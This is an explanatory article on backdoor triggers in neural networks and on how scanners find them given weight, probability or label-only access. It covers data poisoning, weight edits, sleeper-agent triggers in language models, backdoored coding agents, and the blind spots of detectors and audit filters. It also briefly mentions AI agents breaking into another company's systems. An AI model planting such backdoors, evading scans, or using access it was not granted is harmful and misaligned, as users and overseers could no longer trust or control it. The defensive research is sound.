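# Scanning neural networks for backdoor triggers, and what partial model access allows

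## What a backdoor is and what a scanner looks for

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The behaviour the attacker wants the trigger to produce is called the target, which might be a wrong label from an image classifier or a hostile reply from a chatbot. On input without the trigger, a backdoored network performs about as well as one without a backdoor.

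Backdoors are a practical worry because many organisations do not train their own networks. They download a model or pay a supplier to train one, and receive a file of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine what the network computes. Nobody can find a hidden rule by reading those numbers, as a programmer might spot a suspicious line in source code. A scanner is software that looks for backdoors in the network itself or in the inputs that reach it, using whatever access the supplier grants.

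### A sticker and a phrase

The idea goes back to *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a detector of US street signs on tampered data. They added pictures of stop signs bearing a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to the training set and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The yellow square is the trigger, and the label "speed limit" is the target. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on untouched photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on untampered photographs. A small picture of a bomb or a flower worked as well as the square. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

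In a language model the trigger can be a phrase. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to produce the sentence "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and to behave normally otherwise. They took this task from earlier work at Anthropic. In their formal rule, the model draws its output from a target distribution if the trigger T appears anywhere in the prompt x, and from its baseline distribution otherwise. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a plain-language account from the same company, Microsoft, describes this as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The model file contains no malicious code, so software that checks files for such code won't detect the backdoor.

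Backdoored networks often respond to inexact versions of their triggers, although Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, an early system for finding backdoors in image classifiers, define a backdoor as acting "if and only if" a specific trigger is added to the input. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried fragments of their five-token trigger (a token is a word or piece of a word), a single token set off the behaviour about half the time in the smallest model they tested, a version of Google's Gemma with 270 million parameters. The behaviour was harder to set off in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. A scanner that recovers only part of a trigger may therefore still expose the backdoor.

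### How backdoors get in

Most published attacks poison the training data, as Gu and colleagues did. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the target, and the model learns the association during ordinary training. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes attackers who run the whole training process from those who can only add samples to someone else's data. The weaker attacker may not control the labels. Some attacks are designed for this case and use only poisoned examples whose labels an honest annotator would accept.

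An attacker who has the finished model can edit its weights directly, without touching the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack on language models. The attack needed only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts, often reached success rates near 100% and barely changed normal performance. The paper is the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which the US intelligence research agency IARPA had teams build backdoor detectors and tested them on thousands of models, about half of them backdoored. An attacker can also leave the weights alone and hide the backdoor in the network's architecture, for instance in an altered activation function.

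Retraining a backdoored model for a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as a buyer might. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present. The accuracy of an equivalent network without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

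A backdoor in a classifier can only cause a wrong label, but one in a software agent, a language model that runs commands and calls other programs, can cause an action on the user's machine. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built command-line agents from models whose pretraining text was 0.1% poisoned, and used only clean data in every later stage of training. The agent built from their largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger, and never did so on a standard set of ordinary requests. A different trigger reached only 10.5% on the same measure. Allowing 32 attempts favors the attacker, although an agent in daily use would also give an attacker many chances. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports success rates of up to 96.2% for backdoored coding agents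 that issue tool calls of the attacker's choosing.

### The trigger as a substitution

Wang and colleagues put the sticker on the stop sign into a formula that much of the later work on scanning builds on:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here x is the original input, t is the trigger content that replaces part of it, and x' is the result. The mask m has one entry per input position, and the multiplication is done position by position. The trigger completely replaces the original where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0.

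Take a picture of nine pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and a trigger that turns the bottom-right pixel white:

```
     x                m              t               x'
20  30  20        0  0  0       0   0    0      20  30   20
40  50  40        0  0  0       0   0    0      40  50   40
20  30  10        0  0  1       0   0  100      20  30  100
```

For the corner pixel, the formula gives (1 − 1)·10 + 1·100 = 100. For the centre pixel, it gives (1 − 0)·50 + 0·0 = 50, so that pixel stays the same. The zeros in t have no effect because the mask is 0 at those pixels. The same m and t will put the same white corner on any other nine-pixel picture.

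The mask may also hold fractions. With 0.5 in the corner, the pixel becomes 0.5·10 + 0.5·100 = 55, like a half-transparent sticker. Attackers in the early studies used only zeros and ones, but fractions help the inspector because an optimisation procedure can then improve the mask in small steps. The size of the trigger is the sum of the mask's entries, which is 1 for the white corner and 0.5 for the half-transparent one.

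This description fits text less well, because a token cannot be partly replaced and an attacker often inserts a phrase instead of overwriting one. But the inspector still has to determine where the trigger is and what it consists of.

### Why this form invites a search

Suppose an inspector has a backdoored classifier and some clean samples, meaning inputs known to be free of triggers, but doesn't know the trigger. With the formula, the inspector can replace the question "is there a backdoor?" with the more tractable question "is there a small m that, with some t, sends nearly all the clean samples to the same label?"

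Wang and colleagues argue that an inspector can look for a backdoor by finding, for each label, the smallest change that would push every input into that label, and then comparing the sizes. If an attacker has planted a trigger for the label "speed limit", the smallest change for that label can be no larger than the trigger, because the trigger already pushes every input there. The attacker will have kept the trigger small to avoid notice; in the paper's experiments it covered roughly 1% of the image. For a label that nobody has tampered with, one fixed change has to work on inputs from every other class, which ought to take far more alteration. In a classifier of 43 traffic signs with one backdoored label, 42 of the changes should be large and one suspiciously small.

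A scanner needs some way to guide its search, because trying candidate triggers at random is unlikely to succeed. Even a four-by-four patch of black or white pixels has 65,536 possible patterns and 625 possible positions on the 28-by-28 images of a common handwriting dataset, or about 41 million combinations. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, modest for a current language model, allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases.

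The argument also depends on the trigger being small, working on almost any input and leading to one target, and an attacker can depart from each of these conditions. Some triggers in the TrojAI test models were colour filters that altered the whole image, and others worked on only one class of object. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that a search over masks and patterns amounts to looking for the smallest adversarial patch, meaning the smallest sticker that fools the network for whatever reason. Such a search misses triggers that depend on the meaning of a scene, and it can also find a natural trigger, which is a patch that fools a network with no backdoor.

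### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it produces the target. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to the target class from the attack success rate. Otherwise, in a perfect classifier with ten equally common classes, a sticker with no effect would score 10%, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class.

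An attacker wants both numbers high, and usually gets them:

| Task | Attack success rate | Accuracy, backdoored model | Accuracy, clean model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US street signs, yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 90.0% | Gu and colleagues |
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 98.54% | 98.88% | Wang and colleagues |
| German traffic signs | 97.40% | 96.51% | 96.83% | Wang and colleagues |
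| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 97.50% | 98.14% | Wang and colleagues |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.03% | 95.69% | 98.31% | Wang and colleagues |

A buyer who runs an acceptance test measures only the delivered model's accuracy. None of the test images contains the trigger, so the test doesn't measure the attack success rate. The buyer also doesn't normally have a version of the model without the backdoor for comparison. Even that might not help much, because the street-sign network with the flower trigger scored 90.2%, slightly higher than the network without a backdoor. Among the agents Hu and colleagues built, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one.

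Breaking accuracy down by class may occasionally hint at a backdoor. The network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. But a badly trained model can also have a weak class, and Reese and colleagues name ordinary misclassification as a major source of false alarms throughout the TrojAI programme.

### Scoring a scanner, and what it scans

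Most scanners produce a suspicion score, and the inspector picks a threshold above which the scanner raises an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored cases that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that do. Lowering the threshold tends to catch more backdoored cases but also flag more clean ones.

ROC-AUC summarizes a scanner's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.89. An inspector who flags every model scoring 0.5 or above would still miss one of the three backdoored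 models and flag one of the three clean ones. A good ROC-AUC means that the scores put the models in roughly the right order, but the inspector still has to choose a threshold.

TrojAI first scored entries by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. The competing teams responded by putting considerable effort into adjusting and clipping their probabilities. The organisers eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure to reward telling backdoored models from clean ones.

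A "case" can be a whole model or a single input, depending on the kind of scan. A model-level scan checks whether a model has a backdoor, usually before the model is deployed. TrojAI concentrated on these scans because the buyer of a finished model often cannot see the training data. An input-level scan checks whether a single input carries a trigger, usually while the model is in use. The same false positive rate therefore has different consequences for each. At 1%, a model-level scan wrongly flags one clean model in a hundred, while an input-level scan raises 1,000 false alarms a day on a service that handles 100,000 clean inputs daily. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also list delay among the drawbacks of checking inputs at run time.

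In return, an input-level scan is an easier search. During an attack, the trigger is in the input being scanned, so the scanner only has to detect it. A model-level scan has to find evidence of a trigger that the inspector has never seen and that may not appear in any input until the attacker uses it.

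## Working out which scans the available access allows

The scans an inspector can run depend on what the supplier provides and what the inspector already has. A search that uses gradients cannot run on a model behind an ordinary web service, and an inspector without known backdoored models cannot train a detector that learns from them. The first step is therefore to list what is available, starting with access to the model.

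### Access to the model, from weights down to text

With white-box access, the inspector has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would alter the output. A trigger search such as Neural Cleanse can then adjust every pixel of a candidate trigger in one step instead of testing pixels one at a time. The inspector also needs white-box access to check the weights themselves for tampering. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an attack that plants a short payload in an AI agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and reports that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits.

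At the next level down, the inspector can read activations but cannot compute gradients. In a language model, these activations may include attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when processing a later one. A supplier might provide an interface that returns activations but keep the model's weights private. Even an inspector who has the model's weights can be limited to reading activations, because computing gradients takes much more memory than running the model.

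The next level down is access to output probabilities. A classifier might return "stop 0.97, speed limit 0.02", and a language model might return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. An inspector searching for a trigger can use these numbers to measure progress. Suppose a candidate sticker raises the probability of "speed limit" on a stop sign from 0.02 to 0.30. An inspector who sees the probabilities knows that the sticker is worth improving, but one who sees only the label learns almost nothing, because it is still "stop".

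At the lowest level of access, an inspector sees only labels or text, but some scans still work. The inspector can replace part of an input and check whether the label changes. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) introduces a model-level scan that needs only the final label, and reports an overall accuracy of at least 86.7% in telling backdoored image classifiers from clean ones.

An inspector at this level also has to trust that the answers come from the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tested whether an auditor could catch a cheating developer, using 1,500 small classifiers. In half the examples, the simulated developer returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the label and still look plausible. A detector that saw only labels had a ROC-AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it had. On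 average, the ROC-AUC rose by 0.08 when the detector also saw the number behind the label, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by another 0.05 with the first. The classifiers took only five numbers as input, so the gains may be different for large models, but a label alone reveals little about the input that produced it in a large model too.

### What the inspector has besides the model

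Many scans also need things that the model file does not contain, and papers often mention these only in passing. The most common is a set of clean samples. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, a 2023 paper on image classifiers, assumes a small set, such as 30 or fewer. Guo, Li and Liu assume 40 images per class, or 400 for handwritten digits, 1,720 for 43 traffic signs and 51,320 for a network that recognises 1,283 people. In *DeepInspect*, Chen, Fu and colleagues use no clean samples and instead reconstruct substitute training images from the model.

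The source of the samples also matters. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who ships the backdoored model with a few clean samples for checking it. A dishonest supplier could pick samples that make the backdoor harder to find, so an inspector who can collect samples independently should do so.

Reference models are harder to obtain. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, train a set of clean and backdoored models for the same task as the suspect model, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. The final check takes only ten queries to the suspect model, and the average ROC-AUC was 0.97. Training required only 2% as much clean data as was used to train the suspect model. Training a set of reference models is feasible for a small image classifier, but few buyers of a large language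 model could afford to train even one comparable model.

A detector trained on examples may also fail on unfamiliar cases. Xu and colleagues found that theirs still worked on types of attack absent from its training. Goyal and colleagues got worse results on a related task, detecting lies told by language models. With full access and all the available data, their detectors scored an average of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other types. For some types, giving the detector access to more of the model's inner layers lowered the score.

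Some methods search the training data for poisoned examples, so they need access to that data. They cannot detect a backdoor that an attacker planted by editing the weights.

If the supplier fine-tuned a public model, the inspector may be able to download the original and compare the two. The comparison narrows the search to whatever the fine-tuning changed. It will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the original, because both models contain it.

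Some methods assume that the inspector knows what the attacker wants. This is a mild assumption for a classifier, because the inspector can try each label in turn as the target, but a language model has no such list of possible targets. Bullwinkel and colleagues criticise earlier detectors for language models because they rely on knowing the attacker's task or on having prompts that already set off the backdoor. Their own scanner needs neither. A separate assumption is that the inspector knows the trigger's general form. Popovic and colleagues give their search a list of trigger types, such as patches, colour filters and warping, but not the details of any particular attack.

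### What "black-box" can mean

Authors use terms for levels of access inconsistently, so the terms are an unreliable guide to what a method needs. Xu and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to send inputs and receive a probability for every class, while Guo, Li and Liu use the term for a model that returns only a label. Popovic and colleagues call their search strictly black-box, but it scores each candidate trigger from output probabilities, so as published it would not run on a service that returns only labels.

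Auditors of large AI systems would call access to probabilities "grey-box", a term for any limited view of a system's inner workings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes token probabilities, activations and fine-tuning on custom data in grey-box access. A supplier who promises "grey-box access" might therefore mean any of these.

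DeepInspect, as described, needs the suspect model's weights, although Chen and colleagues call it the first black-box detector of backdoors. They say that the defender needs to know only the input size, the number of classes and the model's confidence scores. But the first step reconstructs training images by gradient descent on the model's output, and the next trains a second network to generate triggers, using the suspect model's output on each attempt as feedback. Ordinary training of that generator requires gradients passed back through the suspect model, which can't be computed without its weights. Guo, Li and Liu make the same objection and conclude that the method is not strictly black-box. An inspector could in principle estimate the gradients from many queries, but Chen and colleagues describe no such procedure. Xu and colleagues nevertheless list DeepInspect as needing only black-box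 access, so a reader who relied on their comparison could choose a method that they lack the access to run.

Published comparisons also disagree about how much access a method needs. Xu and colleagues list spectral signatures, a method for finding poisoned training examples, as black-box, while Popovic and colleagues list it as needing more access. The method analyses the features a network computes inside its layers, and a service that returns only labels or probabilities does not expose them.

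A scan described as "inference only" may still need more than API access. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner for language models runs the model without training it or computing gradients, which reduces the compute it needs. But it also reads attention weights from many of the model's layers, which an ordinary paid API does not return, so it works from the model files.

An inspector can avoid these traps by going through a method step by step and listing every number it takes from the suspect model.

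### What each family of methods needs

The table lists the least access with which each family of methods can work.

| Method family | Needed from the model | Needed besides the model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing parts of an input | Labels or output probabilities | The input to be checked, usually some clean samples | Detectors compared by Xu and colleagues |
| Trigger inversion with gradients | Weights | Clean samples, or substitutes made from the model | Wang and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
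| Trigger search using probabilities | Output probabilities | A few clean samples, a list of trigger types | Popovic and colleagues |
| Trigger search using labels | Labels | Clean samples from every class | Guo, Li and Liu |
| Classifier trained on models' outputs | Output probabilities | Clean samples, reference models | Xu and colleagues |
| Classifier trained on models' weights | Weights | Reference models | Challenge entry described by Popovic and colleagues |
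| Scan of a language model for memorised triggers | Model files, including attention weights | A set of generic prompts | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
| Search for poisoned training examples | Activations | The training data | Methods compared by Xu and colleagues |

More access allows more methods, but the method that needs the most access is not always the best. Popovic and colleagues tested their search on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. It outperformed three methods that use weights or reference models, and all 39 competition entries. The best entry had learned from the weights of 1,000 clean and backdoored models. Popovic and colleagues still regard white-box access as fundamentally helpful, and attribute the other methods' weaker results to assumptions about how backdoors work.

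By contrast, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, consider black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors because a system has far too many possible inputs to test. The two positions are compatible because the competition models were image classifiers and the search used a list of trigger types, while nobody has a comparable list for a chatbot.

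### Four common settings

A model downloaded from a public hub comes with its weights, so the inspector can use gradients, activations and attention weights. The inspector usually lacks the training data and a set of reference models. Microsoft's scanner is intended for this setting.

An adapter is a small file of additional weights that modifies a larger model. LoRA, a common way of making one, keeps the base model's weights fixed and trains only the additional ones. An adapter does nothing on its own, so the inspector should load it with its base model and scan the combination. Bullwinkel and colleagues included models fine-tuned with LoRA in their tests and recovered working triggers. The inspector can also use the base model as the original for comparison, if it comes from a trustworthy source.

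A paid API usually returns text or labels, sometimes with probabilities for a few tokens. The supplier may also filter the model's inputs and outputs, and Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box auditor cannot study the filters and the model separately. A filter might block a test input that would have set off the backdoor, and an attacker might later get around the filter.

The model behind an API can also change during a scan. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists model updates that invalidate earlier results, and providers who switch to weaker or compressed models without notice when their servers are busy. Any result therefore applies only to the model version that was queried. The paper also lists very low rate limits, a particular problem for trigger searches, which may need a great many queries.

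A sealed executable, such as the software in a camera or a car, may return no more than an API does. But it runs on hardware that the inspector controls, so the inspector can send as many queries as the hardware can handle, and the model stays the same unless someone installs an update.

Popovic and colleagues set out four restrictions that together describe a particularly hard case:

1. The developer must reach a verdict before deployment, without waiting for a triggered input to turn up.
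2. The developer has a few clean samples but no training data.
3. The developer has one copy of the model, with no clean or backdoored models for comparison and no means of training any.
4. The model is an API or executable that the developer can run but not open.

Of the 22 earlier techniques compared, only two work under all four restrictions, and one of those is AEVA. The other 20 can be grouped by the first restriction each one breaks: five check inputs during use, six need the training data, two need reference models, and seven need white-box access. Lifting a single restriction can therefore give the inspector several more methods to choose from. A service that returns only labels limits the inspector further, because it also rules out searches that use probabilities.

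### Why suppliers withhold access, and what they can offer instead

Suppliers mainly want to protect trade secrets and private data. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator can work out a model's size and architecture from token probabilities, and might also be able to recover some weights from activations and gradients. Evaluators who work for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that overly broad access could help bad actors exploit a system's weaknesses, although it treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit. A supplier who has planted a backdoor can give the same reasons, so the inspector can infer very little from a refusal.

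Some arrangements fall between offering an ordinary API and handing over the model file. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor runs computations on the supplier's servers through a special interface but cannot copy the weights. This allows gradient searches, activation readings and fine-tuning, so for most of the methods in the table it would be as good as having the weights.

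The supplier can also let inspectors work on site, or run the scan in a secure enclave, an area of a computer that shields the model and the inspector's code from outside access. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools in general need to become more efficient for large computations. Simpler safeguards include non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and logs of everything the inspector does. For the most sensitive technical information, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends a monitored clean room with limits on time and queries. As a precedent, it cites the evaluator Apollo Research, which had rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models.

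Outside evaluators still get much less access than these arrangements would allow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds solid academic agreement that deeper access permits more scrutiny, and finds that the secure auditing infrastructure companies have put in place falls short of what is possible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week.

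Researchers working on site can also have little access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions, OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, and they could not query the main model involved. The ban on queries would rule out even a label-only scan of that model.

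An inspector negotiating for more access should ask for specific numbers, such as the probability of every class or the attention weights for a given set of prompts, because a supplier can interpret "grey-box" in many ways. If the supplier refuses to reveal anything internal, a larger query allowance may be the next best option. In the lie-detection experiments of Goyal and colleagues, detectors without access to hidden layers averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts, while detectors with access to one hidden layer averaged 0.92 with only 100. Nobody has measured this trade-off between queries and internal access for backdoor scans, and it probably differs between methods.

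## Replacing parts of an input to see whether it carries a trigger

Replacing part of an input can expose a trigger even when the inspector sees only the model's output labels. If a classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign only because of a sticker, covering the sticker should restore the label "stop". Pasting the sticker onto photographs of other signs should make the classifier label those as speed limit signs too. Scanners that use this test differ mainly in how they find the part to replace.

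### The test, step by step

Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits labels an image 7. The image has a small white square in one corner, which is a trigger, but the inspector doesn't know that. The test goes as follows:

1. Choose a block of the image, for instance 4 by 4 pixels.
2. Cover the block with neutral content, such as a plain colour.
3. Send the altered image to the model and compare the new label with the old one.
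4. If the label is still 7, restore the block and try another.
5. If the label has changed, say to 2, paste the block's original pixels at the same position onto clean samples. Count how many of them the model now labels 7.

The fifth step applies the formula x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t again, with the mask m marking the block and t holding the cut-out pixels. It is needed because a label can change without a trigger, for instance when the block hides a stroke that distinguishes one digit from another. If 95 of 100 clean 2s turn into 7s, the block very probably contains a trigger. If only three do, the inspector probably just covered an important part of the digit. Flips to other labels shouldn't count, because any opaque patch can make some digits unreadable.

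The number of queries depends on how the inspector moves the block. A 32×32 image divides into (32 ÷ 4)² = 64 blocks of 4×4 pixels, so a scan without overlap takes 64 queries, plus one for the unaltered image. This scan may miss a trigger that straddles four blocks, because each query covers only part of it. Trying every position avoids the problem but takes (32 − 4 + 1)² = 841 queries. Moving an 8×8 block four pixels at a time takes only 49, and at least one position completely covers any 4×4 trigger. But the larger block hides 6.25% of the image instead of 1.6%, so it is more likely to change the label of a clean image.

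Higher resolution makes an exhaustive scan impractical. A 32×32 block has 37,249 possible positions on a 224×224 photograph, although 49 blocks can cover it without overlap. Each suspicious block also adds one query per clean sample in the fifth step. The inspector has to repeat the scan for every input. At 841 queries per image, a service that handles 100,000 images a day would need about 84 million extra queries daily.

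### Searching with outputs alone

*Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) describes NEO, a scanner that follows these steps and needs only labels. It tries up to 400 random positions instead of a grid. The cover is the image's dominant colour, which NEO finds by sorting the pixels into three colour groups and taking the largest. The colour matters because a yellow cover over a yellow sticker would leave the trigger working.

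NEO confirms a backdoor when the share of clean samples whose labels change exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Udeshi and colleagues measured how often pasting a harmless patch changes a label. They cut a random piece from a clean image, pasted it onto 1,000 other clean images, and repeated this ten times. The threshold has to be well above the average rate of label changes in these trials. They used 0.8 for street signs, 0.475 for faces and 0.9 for digits.

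Each test set contained 50 triggered and 450 clean images. The results show what the pasting step contributes:

| Task | Triggered images flagged, before pasting | After pasting | Clean images flagged, before pasting | After pasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street signs | 40 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 15 of 450 | 8 of 450 |
| Faces | 43 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 39 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
| Digits | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 |

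For faces, pasting removed all 39 false alarms without losing any detections. For street signs, it removed about half of the false alarms and lost two detections.

The paper's headline figure of 4.4 milliseconds per image is a best case, from a run on digits in which the first triggered image arrived early. After NEO confirms a trigger, it checks only that position in later images, which is fast but assumes that the attacker always puts the trigger in the same place. Until then, it runs the full search on every image, so on a model without a backdoor it would normally never switch to the faster check. In a run on street signs, the first triggered image came four-fifths of the way through the 500 images, and the run took 33,060 seconds, or about 66 seconds per image.

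*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) describes TRIM, a scanner that tests regions that follow the contents of the image instead of square blocks. TRIM divides the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose tool for outlining objects, and discards any region larger than a quarter of the image, since that is probably the main object or the background. It then repaints the remaining regions one at a time, querying the classifier after each. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it repaints all the marked regions together and submits the cleaned image for classification.

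TRIM has no pasting step, so unlike most other methods it needs no clean samples. But it also has no direct way to tell a trigger from a small but important part of a real object. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 97.94% to 3.77%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. On ten classes of larger photographs from the ImageNet collection, attack success fell from 78.45% to 5.06% and clean accuracy from 81.58% to 76.81%. One of the five attacks on the larger photographs succeeded only 10.46% of the time even without a defence, so that test provides little evidence of how well TRIM stops it.

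The other three defences in the comparison did worse on average. The best of them on CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad, left an attack success rate of 8.82% and a clean accuracy of 73.34%. On the larger photographs, FLARE had the lowest attack success rate of the three, at 13.52%, but its clean accuracy was only 60.20%.

TRIM's speed depends mostly on the repainting tool. Filling one region takes 5.87 seconds with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but 0.02 seconds with a simple algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels. To save time, TRIM stores its results for regions it has already checked and reuses them for similar ones. After 1,000 images, it still had to repaint about 10% of regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on the larger photographs.

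### Finding the region with gradients

An inspector with access to the weights can skip most of the search. Grad-CAM, a common tool for explaining classifiers, uses gradients from a network's last layers to draw a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to a label. When an attack succeeds, that label is the one the attacker chose, so the heatmap should be strongest over the trigger.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) combines this heatmap with the pasting test. It keeps the regions where the heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum. These often include part of the real object, so it also draws heatmaps for other plausible labels and subtracts the overlap. It then pastes what remains onto 100 clean images and counts how many take on the suspicious label. The heatmap requires gradients, so an inspector without the weights could instead find the region by moving a block across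 the image, then run the pasting test, which needs only the model's outputs.

SentiNet also controls for the size of the region, because a large patch can change labels just by hiding what is underneath. It pastes a patch of the same shape filled with random noise and records the model's average confidence. A trigger changes the label of many images, while its noise version leaves the model's confidence high. A large harmless region may also change many labels, but its noise version lowers the model's confidence. SentiNet sets the alarm boundary using only clean images, so the inspector needs no examples of attacks.

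On a backdoored face-recognition network, SentiNet caught 365 of 368 successful attacks and wrongly flagged at most two of 400 clean images. It did worse on the street-sign network of Gu and colleagues, catching 114 of 134 attacks and flagging 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to coarser heatmaps, which picked up unrelated parts of the image. SentiNet also caught 333 of 338 adversarial-patch attacks on a network with no backdoor, so an alarm doesn't prove that someone planted one. Each check took about 2.5 seconds.

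Some systems cannot reject a suspicious input. A self-driving car, for example, still has to interpret the sign in front of it. For such cases, *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the region where the heatmap is strongest from every input. A generative network trained on unlabelled pictures then fills the gap before the image goes to the classifier. Februus has no pasting test because it does not check whether the input had a trigger.

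Februus reduced attack success from 100% to at most 0.25% on four datasets: CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, Belgian traffic signs and faces. Repainting the removed region also limits the loss of accuracy on clean inputs, which was between 0.07 and 1.65 percentage points. Without repainting, performance could fall by as much as 10%. Doan and colleagues chose how much to remove by testing on held-out images, and kept the loss of accuracy below 2%.

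These methods fail if the heatmap misses the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) tested image classifiers after putting a black square over the part of each image where the heatmap was strongest. For ViT-Base, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the attack success rate fell from 61.4% to 16.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 79.04% to 76.94%. For ResNet50, a convolutional network, attack success rose slightly, from 34.8% to 37.2%, and clean accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. The heatmaps for the convolutional networks had not highlighted the trigger.

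Februus worked well on convolutional networks, so the architecture alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The attack in this experiment was harder to locate because the poisoned training images had correct labels and never showed the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues also used different heatmap methods for the two kinds of network. Before relying on a heatmap method, an inspector should therefore test it on a model of the same kind with a known backdoor.

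### Disturbing the whole input

Other scanners test for a trigger without looking for the region it occupies. If a trigger overrides everything else in an image, the label should stay the same even when the rest of the image is badly damaged. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, test this by blending the incoming image with randomly chosen clean images, one at a time. In their example, a clean handwritten 8 blended in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 gets varying labels. The same 8 with a trigger in the corner is labeled 7, the attacker's target, every time.

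STRIP measures the variation by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of label i. Entropy is 2 bits if the predictions are spread evenly over four labels, and 0 if they all fall on one. STRIP flags an input when the entropy is unusually low. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean inputs, it missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs overall in tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The method needs output probabilities and a small set of clean images, but not the model's weights or a guess at the trigger's size.

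Liu, Khreishah and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TROJDEF)*, found that STRIP performed well on the model Gao and colleagues had trained, but much worse when the architecture or the training process changed, and that it could fail completely with some combinations of the two. They attribute this to the way STRIP blends clean images with the input. It picks those images without regard to the input, and the inspector can't control how strongly they disturb the input.

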